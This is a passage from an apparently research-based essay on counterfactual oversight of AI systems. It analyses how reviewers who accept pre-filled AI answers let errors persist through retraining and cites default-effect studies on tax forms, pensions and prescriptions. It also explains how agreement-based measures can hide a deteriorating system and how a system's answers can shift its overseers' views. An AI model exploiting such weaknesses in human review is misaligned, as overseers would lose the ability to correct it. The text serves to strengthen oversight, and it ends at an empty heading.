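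Most reviewers judge at least some cases. Suppose a reviewer shown no default would refuse 70% of the time and buy 30%. At *f* = 0.8, the reviewer accepts a default of "refuse" 94% of the time (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.7) and a default of "buy" 86% of the time. The better default still scores higher, but its lead shrinks from 40 points to 8.

The order can even reverse if reviewers rubber-stamp some defaults more often than others. Suppose that reviewers deciding for themselves would refuse 70% of the time and buy 30% of the time. They rubber-stamp "buy" in 70% of cases, because most purchases are routine, but "refuse" in only 20%, and decide the rest for themselves. They then accept "buy" in 79% of cases and "refuse" in 76%. A system that picks its defaults to maximise agreement would show them "buy", even though they would usually refuse if left alone.

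### The error from one round to the next

The yes/no model extends to training in a few steps. In each round, the system shows its answers as defaults, reviewers reply, and the system retrains on the replies. A label can be wrong because the reviewer followed a wrong default, which happens in a share *fd* of cases, or because the reviewer judged the case and got it wrong, which happens in a share (1 − *f*)*h*. So:

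label error = *fd* + (1 − *f*)*h*

With *f* at 0.8, defaults wrong 10% of the time and judgments wrong 5% of the time, 9% of the labels are wrong.

If the learner reproduces label frequencies, and 9% of the labels for some kind of case are wrong, the retrained system gets 9% of those cases wrong. A language model trained in the standard way behaves roughly like this when it samples its answers from its own probabilities. After each round, the system's error rate *e* therefore becomes *fe* + (1 − *f*)*h*. Subtracting *h* from both sides shows that each round multiplies the gap between *e* and the reviewer's own error rate *h* by *f*.

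| Following rate | Start | After 1 round | After 3 | After 10 | After 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (blank fields) | 10% | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 0.8 | 10% | 9% | 7.6% | 5.5% | 5.0% |
| 0.97 | 10% | 9.9% | 9.6% | 8.7% | 7.5% |
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |

The gap halves in about 3 rounds at *f* = 0.8 and in about 23 at *f* = 0.97. If a company retrains every month, that means about three months at the lower value and almost two years at the higher one.

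The calculation is generous. It assumes unlimited data, a learner that adds no mistakes, and training only on the latest round's labels. It also assumes that *f* and *h* stay fixed, and that reviewers follow wrong defaults as often as right ones. The last assumption matters most, because how quickly mistakes are corrected depends on how often reviewers follow the *wrong* defaults. If reviewers notice glaring mistakes but miss subtle ones, the subtle ones will remain after the glaring ones have quickly disappeared.

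### When the most common label wins

A system that acts has to choose one answer. If it is 60% sure of "buy", it buys, and the screen shows "buy" without the uncertainty. Suppose a learner outputs the most common label for each kind of case, and it wrongly proposes "buy" for every purchase where a regulator may suspend trading.

Out of 100 consulted cases of this kind, at *f* = 0.8 and *h* = 5%, reviewers accept 80 without judging. They judge the other 20, refusing 19 and wrongly buying in 1. The training set now holds 81 "buy" labels and 19 "refuse" labels. Because "buy" is still the most common label, the next version proposes it again, and the counts stay the same in every later round.

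In general, the share of wrong labels for such cases is *f* + (1 − *f*)*h*, and the system never corrects the error once this exceeds one half. That happens when *f* passes 50% with a perfect reviewer (*h* = 0), or about 47% with a reviewer who is wrong 5% of the time (*h* = 0.05). Below the threshold, one round of retraining fixes the error, and the fix lasts because followers then accept the right answer.

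Above the threshold, either answer can perpetuate itself. If the first version had proposed "refuse", 99 of the 100 labels would have been "refuse", so the majority label mostly reflects what the first version proposed.

If the log records both the default and the reviewer's reply, it still contains evidence of the error. Reviewers reject 19% of these defaults when they are wrong and would reject 1% if they were right. A developer could look for kinds of case with unusually many rejections, but ordinary training that aims at the most likely answer provides no incentive for this search.

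Real classifiers fall somewhere between the two learners. *Data Feedback Loops* (2022) tested image classifiers on a training set that grew from 50,000 to 500,000 images over 90 rounds, with the model itself labelling either 50% or 80% of the new images. The classifiers increasingly over-predicted dogs, and this error grew faster when the model labelled more of the data. Even as the error grew, overall accuracy rose because there was more data, by 2.4% when the model labelled 50% of the new images and by 1.6% when it labelled 80%.

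### The general theory of self-influencing predictions

In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) developed a general framework for predictions that change what they predict. In their example, a bank predicts that a borrower is likely to default and so charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

"Performative Prediction" distinguishes two goals that are the same when predictions don't affect the data. A *performatively stable* model is the best predictor of the data that its own use produces, so retraining on that data returns the same model. A *performatively optimal* model has the lowest error when each candidate is tested on the data that its own use would produce. A model can therefore score better on the second goal because its use makes outcomes easier to predict.

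Their biased coin shows the difference. With one choice of numbers, the coin lands heads 70% of the time when the forecast is 50%, and each percentage point above 50% in the forecast adds a fifth of a percentage point to the chance of heads. The stable forecast is 75%, because the coin then lands heads 75% of the time. The optimal forecast is 83%. It is miscalibrated, since the coin then lands heads only 77% of the time, but its average squared error is lower because a more lopsided coin is easier to predict. Neither forecast matches the 70% that corresponds to the unaided target.

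Review with a constant following rate *f* does better than the coin in this respect. Reviewers who follow the default reduce the share of unaided answers in the data but don't change what those answers are. So if *f* is below 1, the only stable point for a learner that reproduces frequencies is the reviewers' unaided answers. At *f* = 1, every model is both stable and optimal, so zero error is no evidence of quality.

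Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable model if the data respond weakly enough to changes in the model, relative to properties of the loss function. Without such conditions, retraining can fail to converge. In one of their examples, the outcome is always the opposite of the prediction, so the retrained model alternates between 1 and 0 forever. A reviewer who rejected every default on principle would have the same effect. According to *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026), a single stable model may not exist, or may be too hard to compute, when predictions strongly influence outcomes.

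Hardt (2026) is more optimistic in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*. If part of the outcome does not depend on the model, suitably regularised or normalised retraining finds the direction of that part, however strong the model's influence is. For example, if clicks on a platform are 90% due to the display ranking and 10% due to quality, retraining eventually settles on quality. Hardt also considers language models that train on a mixture of fresh data and their own output. Each round multiplies the model's gap to the fresh data by the self-generated share. This is the recursion above with *f* as that share, so a model that trains only on its own output does not change.

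The optimistic result depends on reviewers continuing to exercise judgment. Hardt's analysis allows the self-generated share to change over time, but the gap closes completely only if the sum of the fresh shares over all rounds grows without limit. Reviewers who relax as the system improves may not meet this condition. If they judge 20% of cases in the first round and halve that share in each round after, about 65% of the original gap never closes.

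Keeping old labels also slows correction, because each new judgment has to outweigh a larger set of old labels. If the original labels contain the error, the set has to grow about 32-fold to halve the gap at *f* = 0.8. At *f* = 0.97, the gap will in practice never halve, because the set would have to grow about ten-billion-fold.

One of Hardt's results could help an auditor measure the strength of the feedback. Each update moves the model by a fixed fraction, *f*, of the previous move, so two consecutive updates are enough to estimate *f*. Suppose three successive versions answer "yes" to some kind of case 40%, 42% and 43.6% of the time. The second move is 0.8 times the first, so *f* is 0.8, and the versions are approaching 50%, the reviewers' own rate. The auditor doesn't need to know the right answers or randomise a default. But the method fails if reviewers' views or habits changed between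 updates, and small samples make the estimate unreliable. Even with 10,000 replies per round, each of these percentages has a standard error of about half a point, which is large compared with moves of 2 and 1.6 points.

### The price in consultations

The main weakness of any argument that retraining will eventually teach a system the answers reviewers would give without a default is that samples are finite. Suppose reviewers given a blank field would say "yes" to 60% of one kind of case and 50% of another, and the system has not yet learned the difference. An 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level requires about 385 consultations on each kind of case.

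If the field is pre-filled, with *f* = 0.8 and defaults split evenly between "yes" and "no" for both kinds, the observed shares become 52% and 50%. The difference is now 1 − *f*, or a fifth, of its former size. The sample needed grows with the inverse square of the difference, so it increases by a factor of 1/(1 − *f*)², or 25, to about 9,800 consultations of each kind. At *f* = 0.97 the factor is about 1,100.

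A large company could perhaps afford that with cheap labels, but it would not be feasible for counterfactual oversight at Christiano's rate of one consultation per 100,000 decisions. If these two kinds of case made up all the traffic, detecting the difference would take some 77 million decisions with a blank field and about 2 billion with a pre-filled one. Rarer kinds of case would take proportionally longer.

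The factor of 25 applies when the training data omit the default that each reviewer saw. Logging the default takes little effort and lets an analyst limit comparisons to cases with the same default, which lowers the requirement to about 3,500 of each kind, nine times the original. No analysis can bring the multiple below five, however, because only one reply in five contains any judgment.

### Simulations of clinical models

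Hospital models are a harder test than the recursion because real learners make new mistakes as they retrain. Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, used records of 31,269 intensive-care patients from 1996 to 2019, about 10% of whom died. If their model wrongly predicts that a patient will die and the clinician believes it, the patient may receive palliative care instead of treatment, and die. The records then show the false alarm as a correct prediction.

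The simulation recorded each false alarm as a death with a probability equal to the clinician's trust, which ranged from 50% to 100%, and then updated the model on the altered records. Without this feedback, a model updated every year did much better than one that stopped learning in 1997. With full trust, the model that had not been updated for two decades did better. The false-alarm rate started at 20% and rose with the updates, but it rose considerably more slowly when clinicians trusted the model less.

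The system's error grows in the simulation, whereas in the recursion it shrinks or stays the same. One reason is that only false alarms could spread in the simulation, so nothing offset them. Another is that an imperfect learner adds errors each round, which reviewers then endorse. If every retraining adds *g* to the error rate, the error settles at *h* + *g*/(1 − *f*). With *h* at 5% and *g* at one percentage point, it settles at 6% with blank fields (*f* = 0), 10% at *f* = 0.8 and 38% at *f* = 0.97, but at *f* = 1 it keeps rising.

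The usual measurements can miss this. In one of the 2020 tests, a standard score for how well the model ranks patients by risk stayed level while false alarms increased, because the model raised its estimates for everyone without changing their order. Adam and colleagues (2022) call the process *error amplification* and warn that a deteriorating model can look stable, or even improving, against the recorded labels. In the yes/no model, if the system is wrong 10% of the time and *f* is 0.97, its answers differ from the recorded labels in only 0.4% of cases.

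Software that looks for mislabelled examples did little to help. On credit-risk data, none of the three methods that Adam and colleagues compared beat chance at finding the labels that the model had corrupted, perhaps because those labels matched the model's own predictions. Simpler models and standard guards against overfitting slowed the damage, as did keeping the original training data when updates were frequent. Keeping that data helped here, despite Hardt's apparently conflicting result, because the original labels predated the model's influence and so anchored the model to good data.

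More encouragingly, Adam and colleagues found that correcting a random half of a model's false alarms preserved the model better than making it more cautious, even though both halved the number that reached the labels. A more cautious model avoids only its borderline mistakes, while people who check at random also catch some that it makes with confidence.

Both papers assume a level of trust rather than measure it, and the 2022 experiments mostly assume total trust. Evidence from real deployments is thin. Colacci (2025), in *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment into clinical practice*, suggests leaving out outcomes that the model may have affected. In a review queue, that would mean discarding every accepted default, and the remaining rejections would be a very unrepresentative sample. Adam and colleagues propose recording the clinician's opinion before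 the prediction appears, for a small random selection of patients. This is similar to combining Christiano's coin with a blank field.

### Retraining on outputs that people choose

Defaults are a special case of a practice now common in generative AI, where people select among a model's outputs and later models train on the selection. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) analyse this kind of loop in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*. Their example is the image generator Midjourney, which offers four images and lets the user pick one to enlarge. They assume that people are more likely to pick outputs with a higher "reward", a number that represents how much people like an output.

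If each model trains only on outputs picked from its predecessor, the average reward keeps rising until the model produces only top-reward outputs, even if no one writes the reward down. With very many candidates per choice, the process is equivalent to reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard way of training chatbots on people's ratings.

This is the most favourable theoretical result for learning from acceptance. With *K* candidates per choice, the guaranteed improvement per round is proportional to (*K* − 1)/*K* and to the variance of the reward (strictly, of its exponential) across the model's outputs. If a person doesn't care which output they pick, their reward has no variance and the model gains nothing. If a share *f* of the picks go to whichever image comes first, the gain is multiplied by 1 − *f*. A pre-filled field offers only one candidate, so *K* = 1, the guaranteed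 gain is zero, and the next model is a copy of the last. Any learning has to come from reviewers who clear the field and write something else.

Selection also makes the model's outputs less varied as it converges on the favourites. Ferbach and colleagues show that mixing in real data each round keeps the model within a bounded distance of the best achievable distribution, while the average reward still ends above its starting level.

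In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) model people's preferences as drifting towards whatever the system produces, instead of assuming they stay fixed. If training uses only selected outputs, any output with a large enough head start can become the only one the model produces and the one people prefer. If training also includes a large enough share of outside reference data, the process reaches the same outcome from any starting point.

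The following rate, *f*, matters a lot when this drift is added to the retraining recursion. Suppose that after each round the reviewers' own views move a tenth of the way towards the system's answers. With blank fields, the system moves all the way to the reviewers' original view. At *f* = 0.8, the two meet after the system has covered 71% of the distance. At *f* = 0.97, the system covers only 24% and the reviewers cover the rest. The system would then match its overseers closely, mainly because its answers had changed their views. Nobody has measured such a drift rate for reviewers, so these figures are only illustrative.

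### When the default is better than the reviewer

If the aim is accurate labels and the system makes fewer mistakes than the reviewer, following the default also improves the training data. With *d* at 2% and *h* at 5%, a following rate of 0.8 gives labels that are wrong 2.6% of the time, compared with 5% when the fields are blank. Retraining on the blank-field labels would raise the system's error rate to 5% in one round. Following slows this increase, and the error rate is still about 3.5% after three rounds.

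Sühr, Samadi and Farronato (2024), in *A Dynamic Model of Performative Human-ML Collaboration*, provide some evidence for this side. In their theory, a firm trains a model on experts' decisions, shows the experts the model's advice, and retrains the model on what they decide next. Quality can rise or fall over successive rounds before it settles, and a firm that measures only how well the model agrees with its experts cannot tell which is happening.

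Sühr and colleagues then recruited 1,408 people online to solve knapsack problems, which involve choosing the most valuable set of items within a weight limit. Participants who received no advice achieved 90.9% of the best possible value on average. Those shown advice worth 72% of the best value achieved 89.4%, and those shown advice worth 92% achieved 92.6%. The researchers infer that repeated retraining would settle at around 92%, slightly above what people manage alone. It would have settled higher if people had always submitted the better of their own solution and the advice, but some submitted a solution worse than the advice even though the screen showed the value of both.

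Bad advice did little harm here. A 20-point difference in the quality of the advice changed the result by about 3 points, which corresponds to a following rate of roughly 0.16 in the recursion. However, participants had to pack the knapsack themselves, so the advice was a suggestion, not a default. They could also see at once what each solution was worth. The study simulated retraining by testing advice at six quality levels, rather than having a model learn from participants.

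Whether a patient has pneumonia doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, and neither does the best solution to a knapsack problem. In tasks like these, a reviewer who defers to a better system improves the data. But in human-anchored AI, the human's judgment is the standard, so the reviewer's considered answer has an error rate of zero by definition, and no default can beat it. The label error reduces to *fd*, so the more often reviewers follow the default, the worse the labels become.

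The standard, though, is presumably what people would say after proper thought, and a tired reviewer with two minutes per case may fall well short of it. A system that learned from hour-long reviews could come closer. In that case *d* is lower than *h*, and following the default helps. To find out whether this is so, someone has to compare the system's answers and the reviewer's own with careful answers that the default did not influence. Accepted defaults can't settle the question, because they match the system's answers either way.

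A system that once met this test can fail it later, because people change their minds. Suppose the system has learned from years of careful reviews in which the overseers wanted to buy shares that a regulator may suspend, and they then decide they no longer want to. Every default for such cases is now wrong. With *f* at 0.8, at least four out of five new labels still record the old policy, so a system that follows the most common label keeps buying.

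## Field studies of defaults and pre-filled forms

The retraining calculations used guesses of 0.8 and 0.97 for the following rate. For more than two decades, economists and psychologists have measured how people respond to defaults in pension plans, clinics, tax returns and charity appeals. The rates they find are mostly below 0.8, but they vary so much that the average poorly predicts the rate for any particular form.

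### The size and spread of default effects

In their meta-analysis *When and why defaults influence decisions*, Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019) pooled 58 estimates from 35 articles, covering 73,675 people. Each estimate compares an opt-out form, on which an option stands unless people decline it, with an opt-in form, on which they have to ask for it. To put yes/no choices and sums of money on one scale, they expressed each difference in standard deviations (Cohen's *d*). The average was 0.68 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83), which researchers conventionally call a medium-sized effect.

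In the 38 estimates that involve a yes/no choice, making an option the default raised its share by 27 percentage points on average. If an experimenter randomises the default and nobody defies it, this difference equals the following rate, *f*. The average *f* in this literature would then be about 0.27, and about 73% of answers would have been the same whichever option was the default. The 40-point gap in the organ-donation experiment is larger than this average.

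The effects vary widely, though. Of the 58 estimates, 46 are clearly positive, ten are not statistically significant and two are clearly negative. Sampling error accounts for only about 2% of the variation. The width of the confidence interval implies a standard deviation between studies of nearly 0.6, so the effect of a default in a new setting could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.5 to 1.8. Almost two thirds of the variation is between studies reported in the same article by the same researchers.

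A negative effect means that some people defy the default. *The Limits of Defaults* (White, Jiang and Albarracín, 2021) cites a study of parents deciding whether to have their sons vaccinated against human papillomavirus. When vaccination was the default, 52% agreed, compared with 75% when they had to opt in. These figures can't be used to estimate the share of people who follow the default, because the calculation would give −23%.

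Jachimowicz and colleagues tested whether defaults influence choices through three channels. Through *endorsement*, people treat the default as a recommendation. Through *ease*, they keep it because changing it takes effort. Through *endowment*, they treat it as something they already have, so changing it feels like a loss. Two coders rated how strongly each study's design engaged each channel. The default effect was larger by 0.32 for each point on a three-level endorsement scale, and by 0.31 where endowment played a part. Ease made no measurable difference.

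The result for ease is weak evidence, because the coders agreed only moderately and few of the studies made the default much harder to leave. Outside experiments, the effort needed to opt out can vary widely. People in Chile could once opt out of organ donation by ticking a box when they renewed their identity cards, but later they needed a notarised statement.

A review screen with a pre-filled answer probably engages all three channels. The answer is the system's best guess, so accepting it looks like taking advice, and it takes one click. In counterfactual oversight, the system has also acted on its prediction before anyone reviews the case, so the default is the status quo, and a reviewer who rejects it is saying that the system has already made a mistake.

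Defaults had larger effects on consumer purchases and probably smaller ones on environmental choices. The effects did not differ detectably between field and laboratory studies, or by whether participants had money at stake. The measured characteristics and channels together left most of the variation in effects unexplained.

### The dispute over publication bias

Journals are more likely to publish positive results, so an average of published effects may be too high. A dispute about this began with *The effectiveness of nudging*, a 2022 meta-analysis by Mertens and colleagues. Nudges are changes to how a choice is presented, such as setting a default. The meta-analysis reports an average *d* of 0.43 across 447 effects from 212 publications.

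Critics quickly reanalysed the data. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, combined several statistical models of publication bias, and the average effect fell to 0.04. Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022), in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, applied three other corrections and got averages between −0.01 and 0.08. Bakdash and Marusich, in *Left-truncated effects and overestimated meta-analytic means*, found that the lower end of the distribution of effects was missing, as one would expect if weak and negative results go unpublished.

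These averages combine defaults with reminders, labels and many other nudges. For nudges that change the structure of a decision, which include defaults, Maier and colleagues found a corrected average of 0.12, with a range of 0 to 0.43, and the data gave no clear evidence for or against an effect. When they kept only the most precise estimate from each study with several results, the average rose to 0.23, and the data were about three times as likely if there is an effect as if there is none. For nudges that only provide information, the corrected average was zero.

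Szaszi and colleagues make an explicit exception for defaults, which they expect to have large and consistent effects. Their evidence is the meta-analysis by Jachimowicz and colleagues, so the exception depends on that paper's checks for bias. One check suggested that eight studies with *larger* effects were missing, and that including them would raise the average from 0.68 to 0.80. Jachimowicz and colleagues suspect that researchers don't bother to write up replications of an effect everyone expects. They also caution that such checks can mislead when effects vary this much.

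Some critics consider the averages meaningless with or without a correction. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2022), in *Meaningless Means #1*, looked up the largest effect on food choice in the Mertens data, a *d* of 3.08. It came from a study in which a cafeteria served bigger portions of pasta on some days, and customers ate more on those days. Barbara Rolls, one of the researchers, told Simmons and his colleagues that the study had involved no nudging.

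Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) explains how an average near zero can hide real effects. About 91% of the observed effects are positive. The correction models assume that true effects follow a symmetrical bell curve, so they estimate that many negative results went unpublished. The same data would arise if most nudges had almost no effect and a few had large ones, and the models cannot distinguish between the two explanations. Even under the models' assumptions, the positive true effects average between 0.26 and 0.44.

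The dispute gives little reason to doubt that defaults can sway many people, but it weakens confidence in any single estimate of how many. For someone who runs a review queue, the variation in *f* between settings matters more than the average. An average *f* of 0.27 across pension plans, light bulbs and vaccination forms is no substitute for measuring *f* on the queue itself.

### Pensions and prescriptions

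The pension figures that Goldin and Reck analysed come from a 2001 study by Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea. The default raised enrolment and also influenced how people saved. Many of those enrolled automatically kept the company's preselected contribution rate and investment fund, a combination that few earlier employees had picked.

More recent work has followed savers for longer and found smaller effects. In *Smaller than We Thought?* (2024), Choi, Laibson and colleagues examined nine American pension plans and accounted for people who change jobs, withdraw their savings or later opt out. They estimated that automatic enrolment raises long-run saving by only about 0.6% of income. In *Default Options and Retirement Saving Dynamics*, Taha Choukhmane found that workers who start without automatic enrolment tend to catch up by saving more later.

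Savers can catch up because the decision stays open for years and each payslip reminds them of it. A consulted case usually closes when the reviewer clicks an answer, and the label goes into the training set. Review is therefore better compared with savers' first response to a pension default, before they reconsider.

Unlike employees choosing a pension fund, who are mostly amateurs, doctors writing prescriptions are experts, and software lets researchers easily change their defaults. Simmons and colleagues mention generic drugs as a case where defaults have a large effect. Patel and colleagues (2016) reported in *JAMA Internal Medicine* that generic prescribing at the University of Pennsylvania's health system rose from about 75% to 98% after the software made the generic version the default and added an opt-out box. However, a generic drug is usually a good choice, so most of the doctors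 who accepted the default had no reason to object.

The number of opioid tablets in a prescription matters more. Montoy and colleagues (2020), also in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, randomly varied the default quantity in the prescribing software of two emergency departments. For each extra tablet in the default, clinicians prescribed about 0.19 more tablets. If clinicians either accept the default or ignore it completely, the following rate is 0.19, close to the roughly 0.16 implied by the knapsack experiment. So expertise and responsibility for a patient do not prevent default effects, but about four fifths of the clinicians' decision seems to have come from something other than the default.

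### Tax returns with wrong entries

Confirming a pre-filled tax return resembles reviewing an AI system's answer more closely than accepting a default savings rate does. A figure on a return is right or wrong, and the person who signs is supposed to know which, whereas people can reasonably disagree about how much to save.

Fonseca and Grimshaw, in *Do Behavioral Nudges in Prepopulated Tax Forms Affect Compliance?*, had 554 British taxpayers file an online return for a fictitious person. Everyone had a profile of the person's income and expenses, including two payments for self-employed work of 25,200 and 27,100 units of experimental currency. Participants kept the income minus the tax they declared and any fines, and earned £29.62 on average. The income field was blank for one group. For others, it contained the correct total or one that either counted a payment twice or left one out. The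 form listed the payments behind the pre-filled total, so an attentive reader could find the mistake without research.

| Pre-filled income | Returns with the correct tax liability |
|---|---|
| None (blank field) | 68% |
| Correct | 73% |
| Too high | 39% |
| Too low | 46% |
| Too low, in a field locked until the person ticks a box | 30% |

The figures for wrong entries are calculated from the coefficients of Fonseca and Grimshaw's regression. The figures cover everything on the return that the experimenters could verify, and some people cheated on other lines.

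The too-high entry is the clearest test, because anyone who accepted it could only lose money. Of the roughly 88 people who saw it, 28 (about 32%) left it unchanged. Each paid 40% tax on at least 25,200 units of income they had not earned, which cost them about £5, or a sixth of average earnings.

When the entry was too low, 27 of about 80 people, again about a third, left it unchanged and under-declared their tax. The error now saved them about £5 unless an audit caught them. Twelve of the 27 also cheated elsewhere on the form, so they may well have noticed the error and kept quiet. The other 15 were honest apart from the uncorrected figure. The similar shares in this group and the previous one suggest that money had little influence on whether people left the entry alone, but with groups this small the similarity may be a coincidence.

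People followed correct entries far more often than too-high ones. With a blank field, 75% entered the right income, and with the right figure already filled in, 99% did. In the yes/no model, that rise requires a following rate of about 0.96 (0.96 + 0.04 × 0.75 = 0.99), compared with about 0.32 for the too-high entry. Evidently, many people checked the figure and kept it if it was right, or at least noticed when something looked wrong. This is good news for retraining, where the rate that matters is the one for *wrong* defaults, but it also means that nobody can estimate that rate from how people treat a system that is usually right.

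Participants who accepted the inflated figure spent 139 seconds on the return on average, and Fonseca and Grimshaw found no significant difference between their times and those of honest participants who had a correct form. A log of completion times would therefore not have helped to tell the two groups apart either.

The table also allows a rough estimate of how often the pre-filled figure must be right for pre-filling to help. Suppose the authority enters the right figure in a share *q* of cases and a too-high figure in the rest. The percentage of correct returns is then 73*q* + 39(1 − *q*), which exceeds the 68% for a blank field only if *q* is above about 85%. If the wrong figures are too low instead, the threshold is about 80%. Both thresholds are uncertain because the difference between 68% and 73% could easily be due to chance. Fonseca and Grimshaw recommend pre-filling only the fields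 for which the authority has extremely reliable information.

The locked field shows that ease can matter, despite what the coders' ratings in the meta-analysis suggest. Having to tick an extra box before correcting a too-low entry reduced the proportion of correct returns from 46% to 30%. Requiring reviewers to give a reason for disagreeing may have a similar effect.

Two other versions of the form with the too-low default included a message that most people in similar circumstances declare more than 40,000 units, and that lower figures are more likely to lead to an audit. The message did not help when it was always on the screen. When it appeared only after someone tried to declare less than 40,000, it recovered about two thirds of the tax liability lost to the wrong default, although the proportion of correct returns did not rise significantly. The experimenters could set that trigger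 because they knew the true income, but the designer of a review screen does not know the correct answers to the cases.

*How choice architecture can promote and undermine tax compliance* reports another experiment with the same top two conditions in the same order. Compliance was highest with correct pre-filled returns, followed by blank returns, returns that overstated the tax, and returns that understated it. Some participants also had to confirm that each figure was accurate. This improved compliance only when the pre-filled amounts were too high, so that confirming an error would have cost the participant money. A reviewer who ticks "I have checked this answer" usually has no such financial incentive to catch errors.

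### What the form leaves out

A pre-filled form can also draw attention away from what it omits. Finland provides the best evidence, because it introduced pre-filled returns gradually from 1995, under rules that differed between municipalities. If the taxpayer sent no corrections by mid-June, the tax office's version took effect. *Prefilled income tax returns and tax compliance* (Kotakorpi and Laamanen, 2016) compared people who received such a return for the first time with people who met the same criteria but lived in municipalities with different rules.

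The share of people claiming the mortgage interest deduction rose by 5 percentage points, or almost a quarter, once the tax office filled it in. The share claiming deductions that weren't filled in, such as the cost of travelling to work, fell by almost 13 points from about 44%. People also became less likely to report wealth and minor sources of income that weren't filled in. Wage reporting didn't change, presumably because everyone knew that employers already reported wages.

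Total taxable income and tax paid stayed about the same, so an official who looked only at revenue would have seen no problem. Kotakorpi and Laamanen could not say how many people confirmed a false entry, because they had no record of what each person should have declared.

The claims that disappeared were mostly small. Kotakorpi and Laamanen favor the explanation that opening the return and learning the rules takes a fixed amount of effort, and people with a small deduction to gain decided it was not worth it. Before the reform, everyone had to make that effort anyway, so they might as well add their bus fares. A blank answer field works in a similar way, since a reviewer who has to open the file to write anything may also report a minor problem. With an accept button, the problem has to seem serious enough to justify opening the file.

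Kotakorpi and Laamanen also describe a Danish study by Gillitzer and Skov, in which many more people claimed deductions for charitable gifts once the authorities filled them in. Denmark introduced pre-filling and automatic reporting of the gifts at the same time, so the study cannot separate their effects. *The Effects of Prefilled Tax Returns on Taxpayer Compliance* reports two online experiments on American returns. Compared with returns people completed themselves, compliance was lower when the pre-filled version left out undocumented income, such as cash tips, and higher when it included an estimate of that income.

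In the shipping-shares example, an AI system that has missed the regulator's note might pre-fill "buy" with a summary of the price forecasts. The reviewer could check every number in the summary, find them all correct, and approve. The tax results suggest that people look mainly at what is on the form, and the regulator's note is not on it.

### Last year's answers

In panel surveys, which interview the same people every year or so, interviewers often read out the respondent's previous answer and ask whether it still holds. This gives the respondent a default answer. It also saves time and prevents false changes, such as when someone describes the same job in different words.

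A German panel survey on the labour market and welfare accidentally loaded wrong information about respondents' past welfare benefits, and interviewers read it out to them. Eggs and Jäckle (2015), in *Dependent Interviewing and Sub-Optimal Responding*, compared the replies with official benefit records and found that a large proportion of respondents had confirmed the false information.

The usual signs of a careless respondent did not predict who would accept the false statement. People with complicated benefit histories were more likely to accept it, which suggests that they could not easily remember and trusted the interviewer's record. A conscientious reviewer may also accept a wrong default when the case is difficult. If so, screening out careless reviewers would leave many errors in place, particularly in cases where human judgment is most valuable.

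### Seconds per decision

Two earlier experiments had not found that people keep defaults more often when they are in a hurry. White and colleagues suspected that even the fast decisions in those studies had been too slow to show the effect. The quick deciders took about 20 seconds in the experiment on light bulbs, and everyone took nearly five minutes in the one on hotel amenities.

Participants in the online experiments earned an extra 10 cents and chose whether to give it to charity. Either donating or keeping the money was preselected. Some participants had two seconds to choose, and others had as long as they liked. Together with several pilots, the experiments produced 2,359 decisions.

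| Time to decide | Donated when donating was the default | Donated when keeping the money was the default | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two seconds | 78% | 33% | 45 points |
| Longer | 61% | 51% | 10 points |

The rate of following the default was about 0.45 under time pressure and 0.10 without it. In the largest experiment, with 637 American adults, people with unlimited time donated almost equally often under either default (66% and 64%).

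Participants who were warned about the two-second limit followed the default less than those who were not. The difference between the two defaults was 46 points with a warning and 65 without. White and colleagues suggest that people who know they will be rushed try to correct for the form's influence. The warning may also let them get ready to click.

Two seconds is barely enough to read a line and move a mouse, so some of these participants may have wanted to change the answer but run out of time. Participants did not report feeling less able to respond, but that is weak evidence that they had enough time. For anyone who did run out, the default replaced a judgment they had already made, which differs from rubber-stamping even though both leave the same record.

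In two of the experiments, even people with unlimited time took only about six seconds on average. That may be plenty for deciding what to do with 10 cents, because there is nothing to look up. A reviewer with a forty-page file may need half an hour to form an opinion, so a reviewer who has one minute is probably in the position of the two-second group. The time available seems to matter relative to the time the judgment requires. None of these experiments varied the time required, so this is an extrapolation.

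### From taxpayers to paid reviewers

Of these studies, the tax experiment is the most similar to oversight, but not every consulted case is purely a question of fact. Whether a fund should buy shares that a regulator might suspend is partly a question of values. Such cases are more like donations and pensions, where the default may help form the opinion it is supposed to record, and a later check against the facts would not reveal this influence.

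Almost all of these studies also observe each person only once, so they cannot show whether an average following rate of 0.27 means that 27% of people always keep the default or that everyone keeps it 27% of the time. If some reviewers always keep the default, a company could find and retrain them, since their approval rates would stand out against those of colleagues with similar cases. If everyone keeps it occasionally, replacing reviewers would not help. Single observations also cannot show what happens to a reviewer's attention after several hundred correct defaults in a row.

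A third of the taxpayers accepted an error that lost them money, and the meta-analysis found no sign that real money weakens default effects. Paid reviewers therefore may not rubber-stamp more than those taxpayers did, even though they typically lose nothing by approving a wrong answer unless someone audits the work. The results for returns with too-low entries apply to reviewers only in part, because reviewers have no motive to cheat the tax office. However, unlike the taxpayers, reviewers are paid to find mistakes, and the clinicians who prescribed opioids show that professionals can keep most of their independence when they see a pre-filled number.

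If these rates carried over to review, they would be low enough for retraining to work. Suppose reviewers follow a given wrong default 32% of the time, as with the inflated tax entry, and err on 5% of the remaining cases. About 35% of the labels are then wrong (0.32 + 0.68 × 0.05), and a system that learns the most common label corrects itself in one round. At the 45% rate measured under extreme time pressure, about 48% of the labels are wrong, and the system only just corrects itself. If fatigue or growing trust in the system raised that rate by another three percentage points, the error would become permanent.

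## Experiments on reviewing a machine's suggested answer

Unlike a taxpayer, who can check a pre-filled return against pay slips and receipts, a reviewer in counterfactual oversight judges someone else's case with a machine's answer on the screen, often with little to check that answer against. Green and Chen (2019) tested this situation directly in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, though with a simple statistical risk score instead of a modern AI system.

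### A pre-filled risk score

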